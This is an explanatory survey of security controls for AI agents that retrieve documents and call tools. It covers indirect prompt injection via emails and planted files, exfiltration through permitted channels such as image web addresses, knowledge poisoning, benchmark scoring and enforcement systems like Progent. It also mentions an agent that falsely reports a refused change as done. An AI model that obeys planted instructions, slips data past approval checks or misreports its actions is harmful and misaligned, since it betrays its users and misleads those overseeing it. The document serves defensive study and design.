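# Architectural controls and model-level guardrails for AI agents that retrieve documents and use tools

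## What these agents do, what can go wrong, and where controls can sit

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can read data and call tools for a user. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a text file. The request triggers an email search, several reads and a write to disk. Companies increasingly connect such agents to their own files, mail and internal tools, often through retrieval, a search step that fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers or acts.

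An agent with this much access can leak what it reads, follow instructions an outsider has hidden in a document, or do more than anyone asked. A company can limit the damage with ordinary software around the model. This software can restrict search results to documents the requesting user may open (per-user permissions on retrieval), give the agent only the tools, arguments and credentials the current task needs (minimal tool privileges), and link each statement in an answer to the document behind it (source-cited answers). A company can also rely on a learned model to recognise trouble, through safety training, protective prompts or a classifier that screens text. How much either approach helps depends on the threat.

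### One request, step by step

Suppose a company has an assistant that can search HR and project files, read email and send messages. Nadia, who leads a project called Harbour, asks it for the project's status and tells it to message anyone whose work is late.

Nadia has signed in, so the software around the model can identify her. It can give the agent her permissions, or run the agent under a service account that can open every file in the company.

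The software then searches an index of passages that it cut earlier from the HR and project files. It ranks the passages only by how closely they match Nadia's question. If the index covers everyone's files, a colleague's appraisal that mentions Harbour may rank near the top, and only a separate permission check will block it.

Next, the software places the best passages in the model's input, along with Nadia's request and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model receives all of this as a single run of text with separators between the parts. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, retrieved documents as partially trusted, and anything a tool returns as untrusted. Retrieved documents are only partially trusted because, although most researchers assume the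 document store is clean, some attacks begin there.

The model now writes a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a request to read the last ten emails about Harbour. The call has no effect until ordinary software runs the tool, using whatever credentials that software holds. The software then adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats. After reading the emails, the model may propose a message to a colleague whose report is overdue, and the software sends it. When the model has no more calls to make, it writes Nadia's answer.

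### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to change what it does. In the direct form, the user types them, typically to override the system prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent will read while it works for someone else. The outsider can do this without interacting with the assistant directly. They may put the text on a web page and wait for a search to find it, or send it in an email.

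Wang and colleagues add a third route, supply-chain injection, for text that enters through the retrieval store or the training data. Greshake and colleagues count a tampered document store as another way to deliver an indirect injection. This wider usage is simpler, and it also treats instructions in a planted project file as indirect prompt injection.

### Six threats to the company assistant

1. *Unauthorised retrieval*: a user obtains documents that they may not open. Nadia asks what project leads usually earn, and the search hands the model a colleague's pay review. She needs no technical skill and may mean no harm. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the same failure in an agent that runs on company-wide credentials, where a developer with no access to a code repository can ask the agent to fetch the code. Security engineers call a program in this position a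 confused deputy: it has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority gets it to act for them.

2. *Injected action*: planted instructions cause an unwanted action. A supplier's email contains hidden text, and the assistant, while summarising Nadia's inbox, tells the finance team to approve a payment. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, distinguish two forms. The agent may call a tool that the user never asked for, or it may call the right tool with the attacker's arguments, so that the message Nadia wanted goes to the wrong person.

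3. *Injected exfiltration*: planted instructions send data to an outsider. The attacker needs private data within the agent's reach and some channel out of the company. That channel can be a tool which the agent has every right to use. *Owner-Harm* (2026), a catalogue of ways in which agents damage the people who run them, lists email, webhooks and file writing.

4. *Poisoned answer*: false documents produce a false answer. Someone adds a file with the wrong contract deadline to the Harbour folder, retrieval feeds it to the model, and Nadia plans around the wrong date. This is knowledge poisoning, and the file need not contain any instructions. Greshake and colleagues describe a close relative, in which planted instructions lead a model to summarise a document wrongly or leave out inconvenient sources.

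5. *Agent error*: the agent errs or oversteps with no attacker present. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that company records often contain overlapping names, so the assistant may send a sick-leave note to the wrong J. Novak. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which tests a staff assistant much like Nadia's, one possible failure is that a system refuses a change and the agent tells the customer that the change went through. Leaks belong here as well. *SG KR AISI Agent Evaluation Data Leakage 2026* (2026), a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, treats leakage in ordinary work as a separate problem from theft by an adversary.

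6. *Authorised misuse*: a user deliberately misuses an agent that they are entitled to use. Nadia is leaving for a competitor. She may open every Harbour file and may send messages, so she has the assistant collect the files and mail them to her private address. Each permission check passes.

The attacker's position differs across this list. *Injected action*, *injected exfiltration* and *poisoned answer* require only that the attacker can write to a source the agent reads. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls this attacker a malicious content provider, who need not be a user of the system. *Unauthorised retrieval* and *authorised misuse* both start with the user, and differ in whether that user is allowed to open the documents. Much of the research covers only some of these cases. Ma and colleagues, for example, assume an honest user and untampered software, so their findings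 apply mainly to planted instructions.

### Where controls can sit

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) classifies a defence by the information it uses to decide whether to allow an action. A defence is model-level if that information comes only from the model and the user's request, such as a refusal, a classification of some text as an instruction, or a plan the model wrote. It is system-level if it uses facts held outside the model, such as who the user is, who wrote a document and what the company's access rules permit.

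An architectural control is a limit that ordinary software enforces based on identity, permissions or the origin of data, without relying on a model to interpret the text. In the company assistant, natural places for such controls are search, where documents come in, and execution, where proposed actions take effect. Christodorescu and colleagues show how narrow minimal tool privileges can be. If a browser agent's task is to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track work, the right policy lets it open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's session. Another architectural control is information-flow control, in which software labels data by origin or secrecy and blocks any action that would send the data somewhere its label does not allow.

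Model-level guardrails work on the text itself. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved documents, wrap those documents in warnings, or run a second model that reads inputs or outputs and flags violations. These guardrails can handle cases that no written rule covers. Enforced limits lack that flexibility, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of permission systems, states that deterministic systems "demand exacting policy specifications".

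Many designs use hybrid controls, which are enforced limits whose rules, labels or exceptions come from a model. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a gateway between the agent and company systems that sorts requests by type of action, sensitivity and risk. Code decides the clear cases, and a "semantic engine" handles those that depend on context or purpose. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) have a model write both a plan (what the agent will do) and a policy (what it may do), after which a separate enforcer checks each action against the policy. They involve a model because the tightest policy can't always be written in advance. For example, if a user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack using details in a message from Bob, the colleague's username and channels are unknown until the agent reads that message.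 But an attacker could also have written text in the message, so the policy now depends on text that may be hostile.

A control is "hybrid" in this sense when a model helps determine the limit itself. This is narrower than the "mixed" defence that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe, where software determines which actions are allowed and a model chooses among them. Nearly any useful agent under access rules would count as mixed.

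Other authors classify these controls differently, and they disagree most about protective training. SecAlign, for example, trains a model to prefer trusted instructions to ones found in data. Ma and colleagues call it "system-level" because it constrains what the agent may do, while *RATION* (2026), a paper on risk-based access control, calls it "model-level". The classification of classifiers varies too. *PromptArmor* (2025) puts detection in a separate class, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, counts a second model that vetoes actions as part of the architecture.

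| Source | Classes | Protective training | A separate model that screens or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and Schroeder de Witt | model-level, system-level, mixed | model-level | model-level |
| Ma and colleagues | prompt-level, filter-based, system-level | system-level (SecAlign) | filter-based |
| Wang and colleagues | text, model, execution | model | text, or execution if it checks actions |
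| *PromptArmor* | training, detection, prompt augmentation, system-level | training | detection |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | model, architecture, infrastructure | model | architecture |

These labels affect how to interpret results, because an average over "system-level" defences in *AutoDojo* can combine a retrained model with a hard limit on tool calls, and only the limit is an architectural control.

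Source-cited answers don't fit neatly into any of these schemes. Software can require a link for each statement and check that the linked document exists and that Nadia may open it, but Nadia or another model has to read the document to judge whether it supports the statement. The citation also arrives last, when the agent may already have sent its messages. It can help her catch a *poisoned answer* or some kinds of *agent error*, but it does not block an action. It may even make her less careful. Greshake and colleagues warned that users could come to rely too much on models that cite sources, and that a search chatbot can summarise a cited document inaccurately while sounding well grounded.

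### How researchers score the tests

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the common test bed for indirect prompt injection. It simulates four settings in which an agent calls tools that read and change stored data. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and attacker goals, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. The test cases pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting.

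| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has grown since its launch. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs, and UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo*, a version for the British government's evaluation software, adds a workspace with terminal access. Researchers still use the benchmark regularly. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through the original four settings.

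AgentDojo reports three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. Clean utility, which Debenedetti and colleagues call benign utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects. Fixed code computes all three, mostly by checking the stored data after the run, for example for a money transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

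An attack success rate means little without clean utility beside it, since an agent that refuses every task would have a rate of zero but be useless. It matters just as much whether the rate is counted per attempt or per case. If one planted text succeeds in 5% of cases, an attacker with ten independent tries at the same case would get through about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so both figures could describe the same agent. AgentDojo sometimes accounts for this by counting a case as lost if any attack in a set works.

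Researchers use a static attack unchanged against every defence, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. Adaptive attacks vary widely in effort. The attacker in *AutoDojo* can write to at least one place that the agent reads, can try repeatedly, and learns only whether each try succeeded. This attacker does not know which defence is running, but can rent a strong model to draft new versions. At the other extreme, some researchers give the attacker the model's weights and full knowledge of the defence. A good score against static attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because the defence may detect only the phrasing of those particular attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues made this point in 2024 and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, but many later evaluations used only the fixed set.

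AgentDojo has gaps that matter for the company assistant. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy during the task, so the benchmark favours defences that fix both at the start. The user's request is always legitimate, so the scores do not cover *unauthorised retrieval* or *authorised misuse*. Runs without an attack show how often an agent fails at a task, but not how much harm the failure would have caused.

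## The security argument for limits enforced outside the model

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text, with no grammar to separate them. Training can make a model unlikely to follow an instruction that an outsider planted in a document, but cannot rule it out. Architectural controls are software outside the model that can allow or block a proposed tool call based on the user's identity and the call's arguments, whatever text the model has read. The possible harm is then limited to what the permitted calls can do. This limit is useful only to the extent that the permissions are narrow, and several objections to the argument start from that point.

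### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he explains that he considers the underlying problem the same. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written website pastes visitors' input into its database queries, so a visitor who types SQL into a form may be able to read or change the whole database.

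Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the blanks with the visitor's text. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to store or compare, and does not run it as a command.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare limits enforced outside the model to earlier security repairs. Attackers used to run their own code by overfilling a program's memory, and one remedy was to mark regions of memory as non-executable. They also planted scripts in web pages, until sites began to encode visitors' text so that browsers would display it instead of running it. These repairs changed what input could do, so engineers no longer had to recognise every malicious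 input.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure exists. A database engine treats commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from the tokens so far. Developers can put markers around a retrieved document, but the model has no parser that enforces them. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully cured the way SQL injection was.

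A perfect barrier might not even be desirable. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often need to take direction from what they read. An agent asked to summarise a GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on another and sensibly decide to summarise both. Tool documentation also changes an agent's behaviour by design. The researchers say that whether a new instruction is a useful adjustment or an attack depends on who supplied it and how far it changes the task, neither of which can be reliably judged from its wording.

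### How well models separate instructions from data

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures this weakness. In one test case, the model has to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the researchers insert an unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis by accident, so if it appears, the model has answered the question. The researchers run each case twice, once with the question among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the question in the data, where it should not.

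Formally, for a model g, a task s, data d and an inserted question x, the separation score is the average over many cases of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how much the two distributions of outputs differ. A model that merely joined its two inputs together would produce the same outputs both times and score zero. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers estimate it from the telltale words. They take the cases in which the model answers the question when it stands among the instructions, and count the share in which it does not answer when the question stands in the data. Their utility score is the share of questions that the model answers when it should.

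They tested nine models on 9,160 cases, then tried to improve the scores with better prompts and with fine-tuning (further training on examples). The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Model | Separation, untreated | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, untreated | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | not tested | 83.3 | not tested |
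| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| Average of the seven models other than GPTs | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 50.0 |

Larger models were not better at separating instructions from data. Without mitigations, GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, well above GPT-4, perhaps because weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once. Fine-tuning raised separation scores sharply but made the models worse at following instructions.

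The untreated scores probably make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, although developers train chat models to do what the user's message asks. GPT-4 with a good prompt is a fairer case, and it still answered hundreds of questions it should have ignored. GPT-4 also helped to write the test set, which may have raised its score. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the inserted questions were harmless. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments cannot prove that separating instructions from data is impossible, but the results support the more modest claim that models ignore planted instructions only some of the time.

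A later attempt, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), changed the model itself. The surrounding software labels each token as instruction or data, and the model applies a fixed rotation to the vectors that represent data tokens, so the same word enters as a different vector depending on its role. Across models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this raised the separation of instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points with little loss of utility. The average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set of injection tests and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. The training included no examples of attacks, so adding them might improve these results. But the effect of a token labelled as data still depends on the model, so this is a model-level guardrail despite the word "architectural" in the paper's title.

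### The bound on harm

Let A be the set of calls that the agent's tools and credentials make possible, and P the smaller set that the enforcing software lets through. Let H(S) be the greatest total harm that any sequence of calls from a set S could do in one run. The definition uses sequences because two calls that are harmless on their own, such as opening a file and sending an email, can do harm together.

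If every executed call lies in P, then

harm in one run ≤ H(P)

no matter what the model read or proposed. A guardrail leaves A unchanged and lowers the probability f that an attack gets through. This gives

expected harm per attempt ≤ f × H(A)

and the worst case remains H(A) as long as f is above zero. David C describes this worst case informally when he tells designers to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools.

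Suppose an attack on the unguarded model succeeds with probability q, whatever the attacker's goal. The guardrail then multiplies the bound on expected harm by f/q, and the limit multiplies it by H(P)/H(A). The control with the smaller ratio is more effective, and using both multiplies the bound by the product of the two ratios.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Nadia's assistant reads a supplier's email that contains hidden instructions. The assistant runs under a service account that can open every HR and project file and send email to any address. In the worst outcome, it emails the company's payroll data to an outsider, which costs the company €1,000,000. The attack works 50% of the time against the model without a guardrail and 2% of the time with one.

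A narrow limit would let the assistant read only the Harbour files that Nadia may open and message only the four colleagues on the project. The worst outcome would then be a false message that wastes a day of their time and costs €1,000. But suppose Nadia also deals with suppliers and customers, so the company lets the assistant read everything she may open and write to anyone. The assistant still couldn't reach the payroll data, but it could reach Harbour's contracts and prices, and losing those would cost €800,000.

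| Controls in place | Worst outcome | Attack succeeds | Expected loss per attempt, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1,000,000 | 50% | €500,000 |
| Guardrail | €1,000,000 | 2% | €20,000 |
| Narrow limit | €1,000 | 50% | €500 |
| Wide limit | €800,000 | 50% | €400,000 |
| Wide limit and guardrail | €800,000 | 2% | €16,000 |

The guardrail divides the expected loss by 25. The narrow limit divides it by 1,000, but the wide limit divides it by only 1.25. If Nadia writes to customers all day and so needs the wide limit, the guardrail reduces the expected loss far more than the limit does.

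The narrow limit protects better against repeated attempts. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting past the guardrail at least once, and one success is enough to lose the payroll data. Under the narrow limit, 50 successful attacks would cost at most €50,000.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, in coding tasks against an automated attacker that adapts its attempts. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so the attacker evidently fails in some cases however often it tries.

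The bound, too, holds only if the enforcing software works correctly, every route by which the agent can affect the world passes through it, and the harm comes from a call. H(P) does not cover a *poisoned answer*, because a false statement in Nadia's answer can appear without a call.

### The older principles

Security engineers worked out most of these conditions decades before language models. In 1972, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks attempts to access something against a policy. It must run on every attempt, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

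A language model would be a poor reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that even if one correctly denied unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker could target the remaining 1%. Nobody can prove that the model will always apply the policy, and attackers can use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but get through. The problem is milder when the model writes the policy and an ordinary program enforces it, but people then have to verify a policy that may change with every task.

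Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 list of design principles includes least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege, the principle behind minimal tool privileges, shrinks P. Complete mediation means that the software checks every access, and without it the bound fails. For example, if Nadia's assistant needs approval to send an email but can load an image from any web address, an attacker can have it send out stolen data in the image's address without using the email tool.

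Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model addresses contamination by untrustworthy data. A program that reads such data drops to the data's level of trust, and a program at a low level may not change anything at a higher one. David C describes a version of this rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would make the assistant nearly useless, because after reading one supplier's email it could do no more inside the company than the supplier could. Biba's scheme therefore needs a trusted way to raise the level again, such as Nadia's approval of a particular message. Research systems such as CaMeL and FIDES apply related rules by labelling data, while Progent enforces least privilege on each tool call.

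Norm Hardy introduced the idea of the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler with permission to write to a protected billing file. A user without that permission could name the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler would overwrite it. One remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and grants the right to use it. The program then acts with the authority that came with the request rather than all of its own.

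If the company assistant searches with Nadia's permissions, she cannot use it to retrieve documents she isn't authorised to see, such as a colleague's pay review. But a supplier whose email redirects the assistant can still use her permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and recommends that designers reduce the damage a model can do, or not use one where the remaining risk is too high.

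### Rules about combinations of powers

Restricting permissions one tool at a time can miss harmful combinations of capabilities. Willison calls one such combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the private data and send it out. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such theft between 2023 and 2025, and reports that vendors usually fixed them by closing the outgoing channel. A single tool can supply all three capabilities. For example, one connector for GitHub, where programmers store code, could read public issues that anyone may write, open private repositories and publish changes.

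Willison advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers that a failing grade in web security. His rule addresses only data theft, so an agent that follows it could still delete files or approve a payment on an attacker's instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the rule to cover such actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

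- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to them.

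Nadia's request needs all three properties, because the assistant reads outside email, opens private files and sends messages. Her company could use the remedies Meta gives for an email assistant. The software could let the assistant process email only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or restrict outgoing messages to trusted recipients or to drafts that a person has approved. Removing access to private data would defeat the purpose of Nadia's request. Restricting recipients to colleagues would stop an *injected exfiltration*, but a planted instruction could still make the assistant tell the finance team to approve a payment. Only approval of the message itself would address that *injected action*, and Meta warns that users may confirm such requests without reading them.

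Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It does not rely on the rule to prevent an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. Meta also hopes that overseeing models may eventually take over some of the approvals, which would turn the rule from an architectural control into a hybrid one.

### Objections

Useful agents need wide permissions, which loosen the bound, as the invented figures for Nadia's customer emails show. Defenders of external limits reply that an agent may need many powers over a year but few in any one task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends giving the agent short-lived credentials for each task and pausing for a new decision if the task needs more access. This helps most when requests are specific, and less with a background agent that sorts mail all night. Meta concedes that human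 approval can be disruptive or ineffective for such agents.

Redefining P for every task is also hard. Christodorescu and colleagues extend their example of the agent that comments on a GitLab issue. The user next asks for a summary, which requires different permissions, but by now the agent's input may contain hostile text from the first task. Clearing the input would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. They treat this as an open research problem, so anyone who replies that permissions can follow the task is claiming more than current systems can reliably do.

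Critics also object that rules cannot judge meaning. Code can check a recipient's address but not whether a message is misleading. Sometimes it cannot tell what an action is, because a browser agent may produce only clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that partly solves this by checking the requests the browser sends to a website, where the same action has a clearer form. The objection also applies to guardrails, since models judge meaning unreliably. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI reports that classifiers placed in front of an agent usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

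A permitted act can still be harmful. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but the renewal signs a contract that nobody authorised. OpenAI recommends independent approval for new commitments, which in effect removes a class of acts from P. A check on outgoing actions also comes too late for some harms. If an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts a reply, approval can stop the reply, but the agent has still read the records and may disclose them by another permitted route. Nor does requiring approval prevent *authorised misuse*, since the user would approve each call herself.

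Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise the last complaint in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, arguing that system-level defences demand substantial redesign, suit a very limited set of tasks and lose much of their utility when data should determine what the agent does. They propose a model that developers can add to an existing agent, without rebuilding it, to remove injected instructions from incoming text. They accept that the most sophisticated attacks may defeat it, and they did not test it against attacks found by automated optimisation.

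Some architectural controls require more redesign of the agent than others. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent, whereas Progent can run as a proxy that checks tool calls and leaves the agent's internals alone. Restricting a search to the user's own files or removing an unused email tool doesn't require redesigning the model's reasoning either. Someone still has to decide the rules and keep them current. The labels that mark text as trusted or untrusted can also be wrong from the start, for example when a user pastes hostile text into a request that the software treats as trusted.

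### Official guidance and developers' positions

David C's article for the NCSC puts design ahead of detection. He wants safeguards that limit what the system can do without relying on a language model. He would then add measures that make attacks harder, such as marking external content as data. He warns against filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword endlessly, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also asks companies to log tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed calls may reveal the attack.

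OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. It lists "excessive agency" as a separate risk and has a further list for agents. OpenAI cites both in its guide. Narisetty and colleagues note that OWASP's guidance acknowledges that guardrail models are themselves open to injection.

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) summarized the replies. It records commenters' views and is not a NIST standard for agents.

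In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI recommends both enforced controls, which can block a payment or a destination, and advisory checks, in which a model flags doubtful cases for review. Advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. OpenAI also asks companies to estimate an agent's "effective blast radius", the harm still possible after enforced controls, and its "maximum completed effect", the most serious result the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to decide again. Both are close to H(P), although the second also accounts for approvals.

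OpenAI's March 2026 article compares an agent to a customer-service worker. Callers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the employer caps refunds in software. Similarly, when ChatGPT would send information from a conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Yet OpenAI states that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail earlier, because safety training leads the model to refuse. It gives no figures, and it knows only of attacks that it detects or that others report.

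The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging" and expects the problem to take years of work. The site calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to online scams misleading. OpenAI and Meta sell or deploy agents and have little to gain from admitting that their models can be manipulated, so this admission is more credible than their claims about how well particular safeguards work.

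## How tool privileges and data-flow rules are enforced

Although a useful assistant needs different permissions for each request, researchers have designed several kinds of software to keep those permissions narrow, from fixed lists of tools to systems that track where each piece of data came from.

Nadia asks the assistant to summarise Alice's latest email and reply. Alice works for one of Harbour's suppliers. To write the reply, the assistant also reads Nadia's notes on the project, which record the highest price she would pay. Someone at the supplier who shares Alice's mailbox has hidden instructions in the email. They could aim for any of these results:

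- *outside email*: the assistant sends Harbour's contracts to an address the attacker controls;
- *leaking reply*: the reply to Alice reveals Nadia's highest price;
- *false summary*: the assistant tells Nadia that Alice has accepted a delivery date that Alice never mentioned.

### Tool lists, credentials and approval

The simplest control is a fixed list of allowed tools. For this request, the software could let the assistant read email, read notes and send email, and disable everything else. As long as every call passes through that software, no other tool can run. With file search disabled, the assistant can't fetch the contracts from the project folder. But it can still send the attacker anything it can read with the remaining tools, including a contract attached to an old email.

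A model can also choose the list. The tool filter, a hybrid control that researchers often test on AgentDojo, has a model pick the tools that the request needs before the agent reads any outside data. Software then removes the rest. Whoever chooses the list, it can only allow or block a whole tool, so letting the assistant reply to Alice by email also lets it email anyone else.

Narrower permissions can help. A credential might open only Alice's messages, and the sending tool might accept only replies to the person who wrote the original email. This would block the outside email whatever the model proposed, but it would not control what the reply says. The developer would also have to prepare such restrictions for each kind of request.

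The software can also hold the reply until Nadia approves it. If it shows her the exact recipient and text, and then sends exactly that, no message leaves without her consent. This helps less if she isn't paying attention. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) add that attackers can use social engineering on the person who approves. An attacker could also combine attacks, using a *false summary* to make a harmful reply look reasonable to Nadia.

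### Progent: rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, extend the tool list with rules about arguments. Their system puts a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, says whether it allows or forbids the call, and sets conditions on the arguments. In simplified notation, the rules for Nadia's request might be:

```
allow read_email  when sender == "Alice" and count == 1
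allow read_notes  when project == "Harbour"
allow send_email  when to == "Alice"
```

The checker applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message by default, so the assistant can continue with the reply after a blocked attempt to send the contracts. A rule can instead stop the agent or refer the call to the user.

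These rules block the *outside email* because its recipient isn't Alice. They allow the *leaking reply* because it uses the right tool and the right recipient. A rule could search the body for something that looks like a price, but Progent doesn't track where the text came from. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding this tracking, but note that a checker with access only to what goes into and out of the tools cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

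A language model writes these rules for each request, because writing them by hand would be impractical. The model receives Nadia's request and the list of tools, but no outside data. Companies, developers and users can add standing rules, which override the model's. If a standing rule forbids a call, the rules written for the task cannot permit it. A broad standing permission also lets a call through even when the task's rules would block it.

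The rules sometimes have to change during the task. Suppose Alice asks when the site will be ready, and the answer is in the project schedule. The assistant now needs a permission that the original rules don't include. After each tool call, a model sees the call but not the result, and decides whether the rules may need updating. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new set.

An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula holds, then compares the two sets. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

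A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Hidden text may cause the model to request more privileges, but the software will not grant them without approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

This guarantee does not ensure that the first policy was narrow enough. That depends on whether the request is honest and reasonably clear, and on how the model interprets it. Hidden text might also cause the model to remove a permission that the task needs. The solver would accept the change because it narrows the policy, and Nadia would get no reply.

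The setting for approving expansions matters more. A company can have the software refuse all expansions, accept them all, follow rules for particular tools or ask a person. If the software accepts them all, monotonic confinement no longer limits anything. Shi and colleagues used the accept-all setting in most of their experiments to represent a careless user. The low attack success rates in those experiments depend partly on a model-level safeguard, because the policy-writing model declined to add what the attacker wanted.

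Xiang and colleagues, who cite the Progent paper under an earlier title, object that Progent lets a model read unrestricted outside text before rewriting the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern and notes that people who write policies by hand also make mistakes. The solver check answers the objection about the model well, if someone refuses unjustified expansions of the policy.

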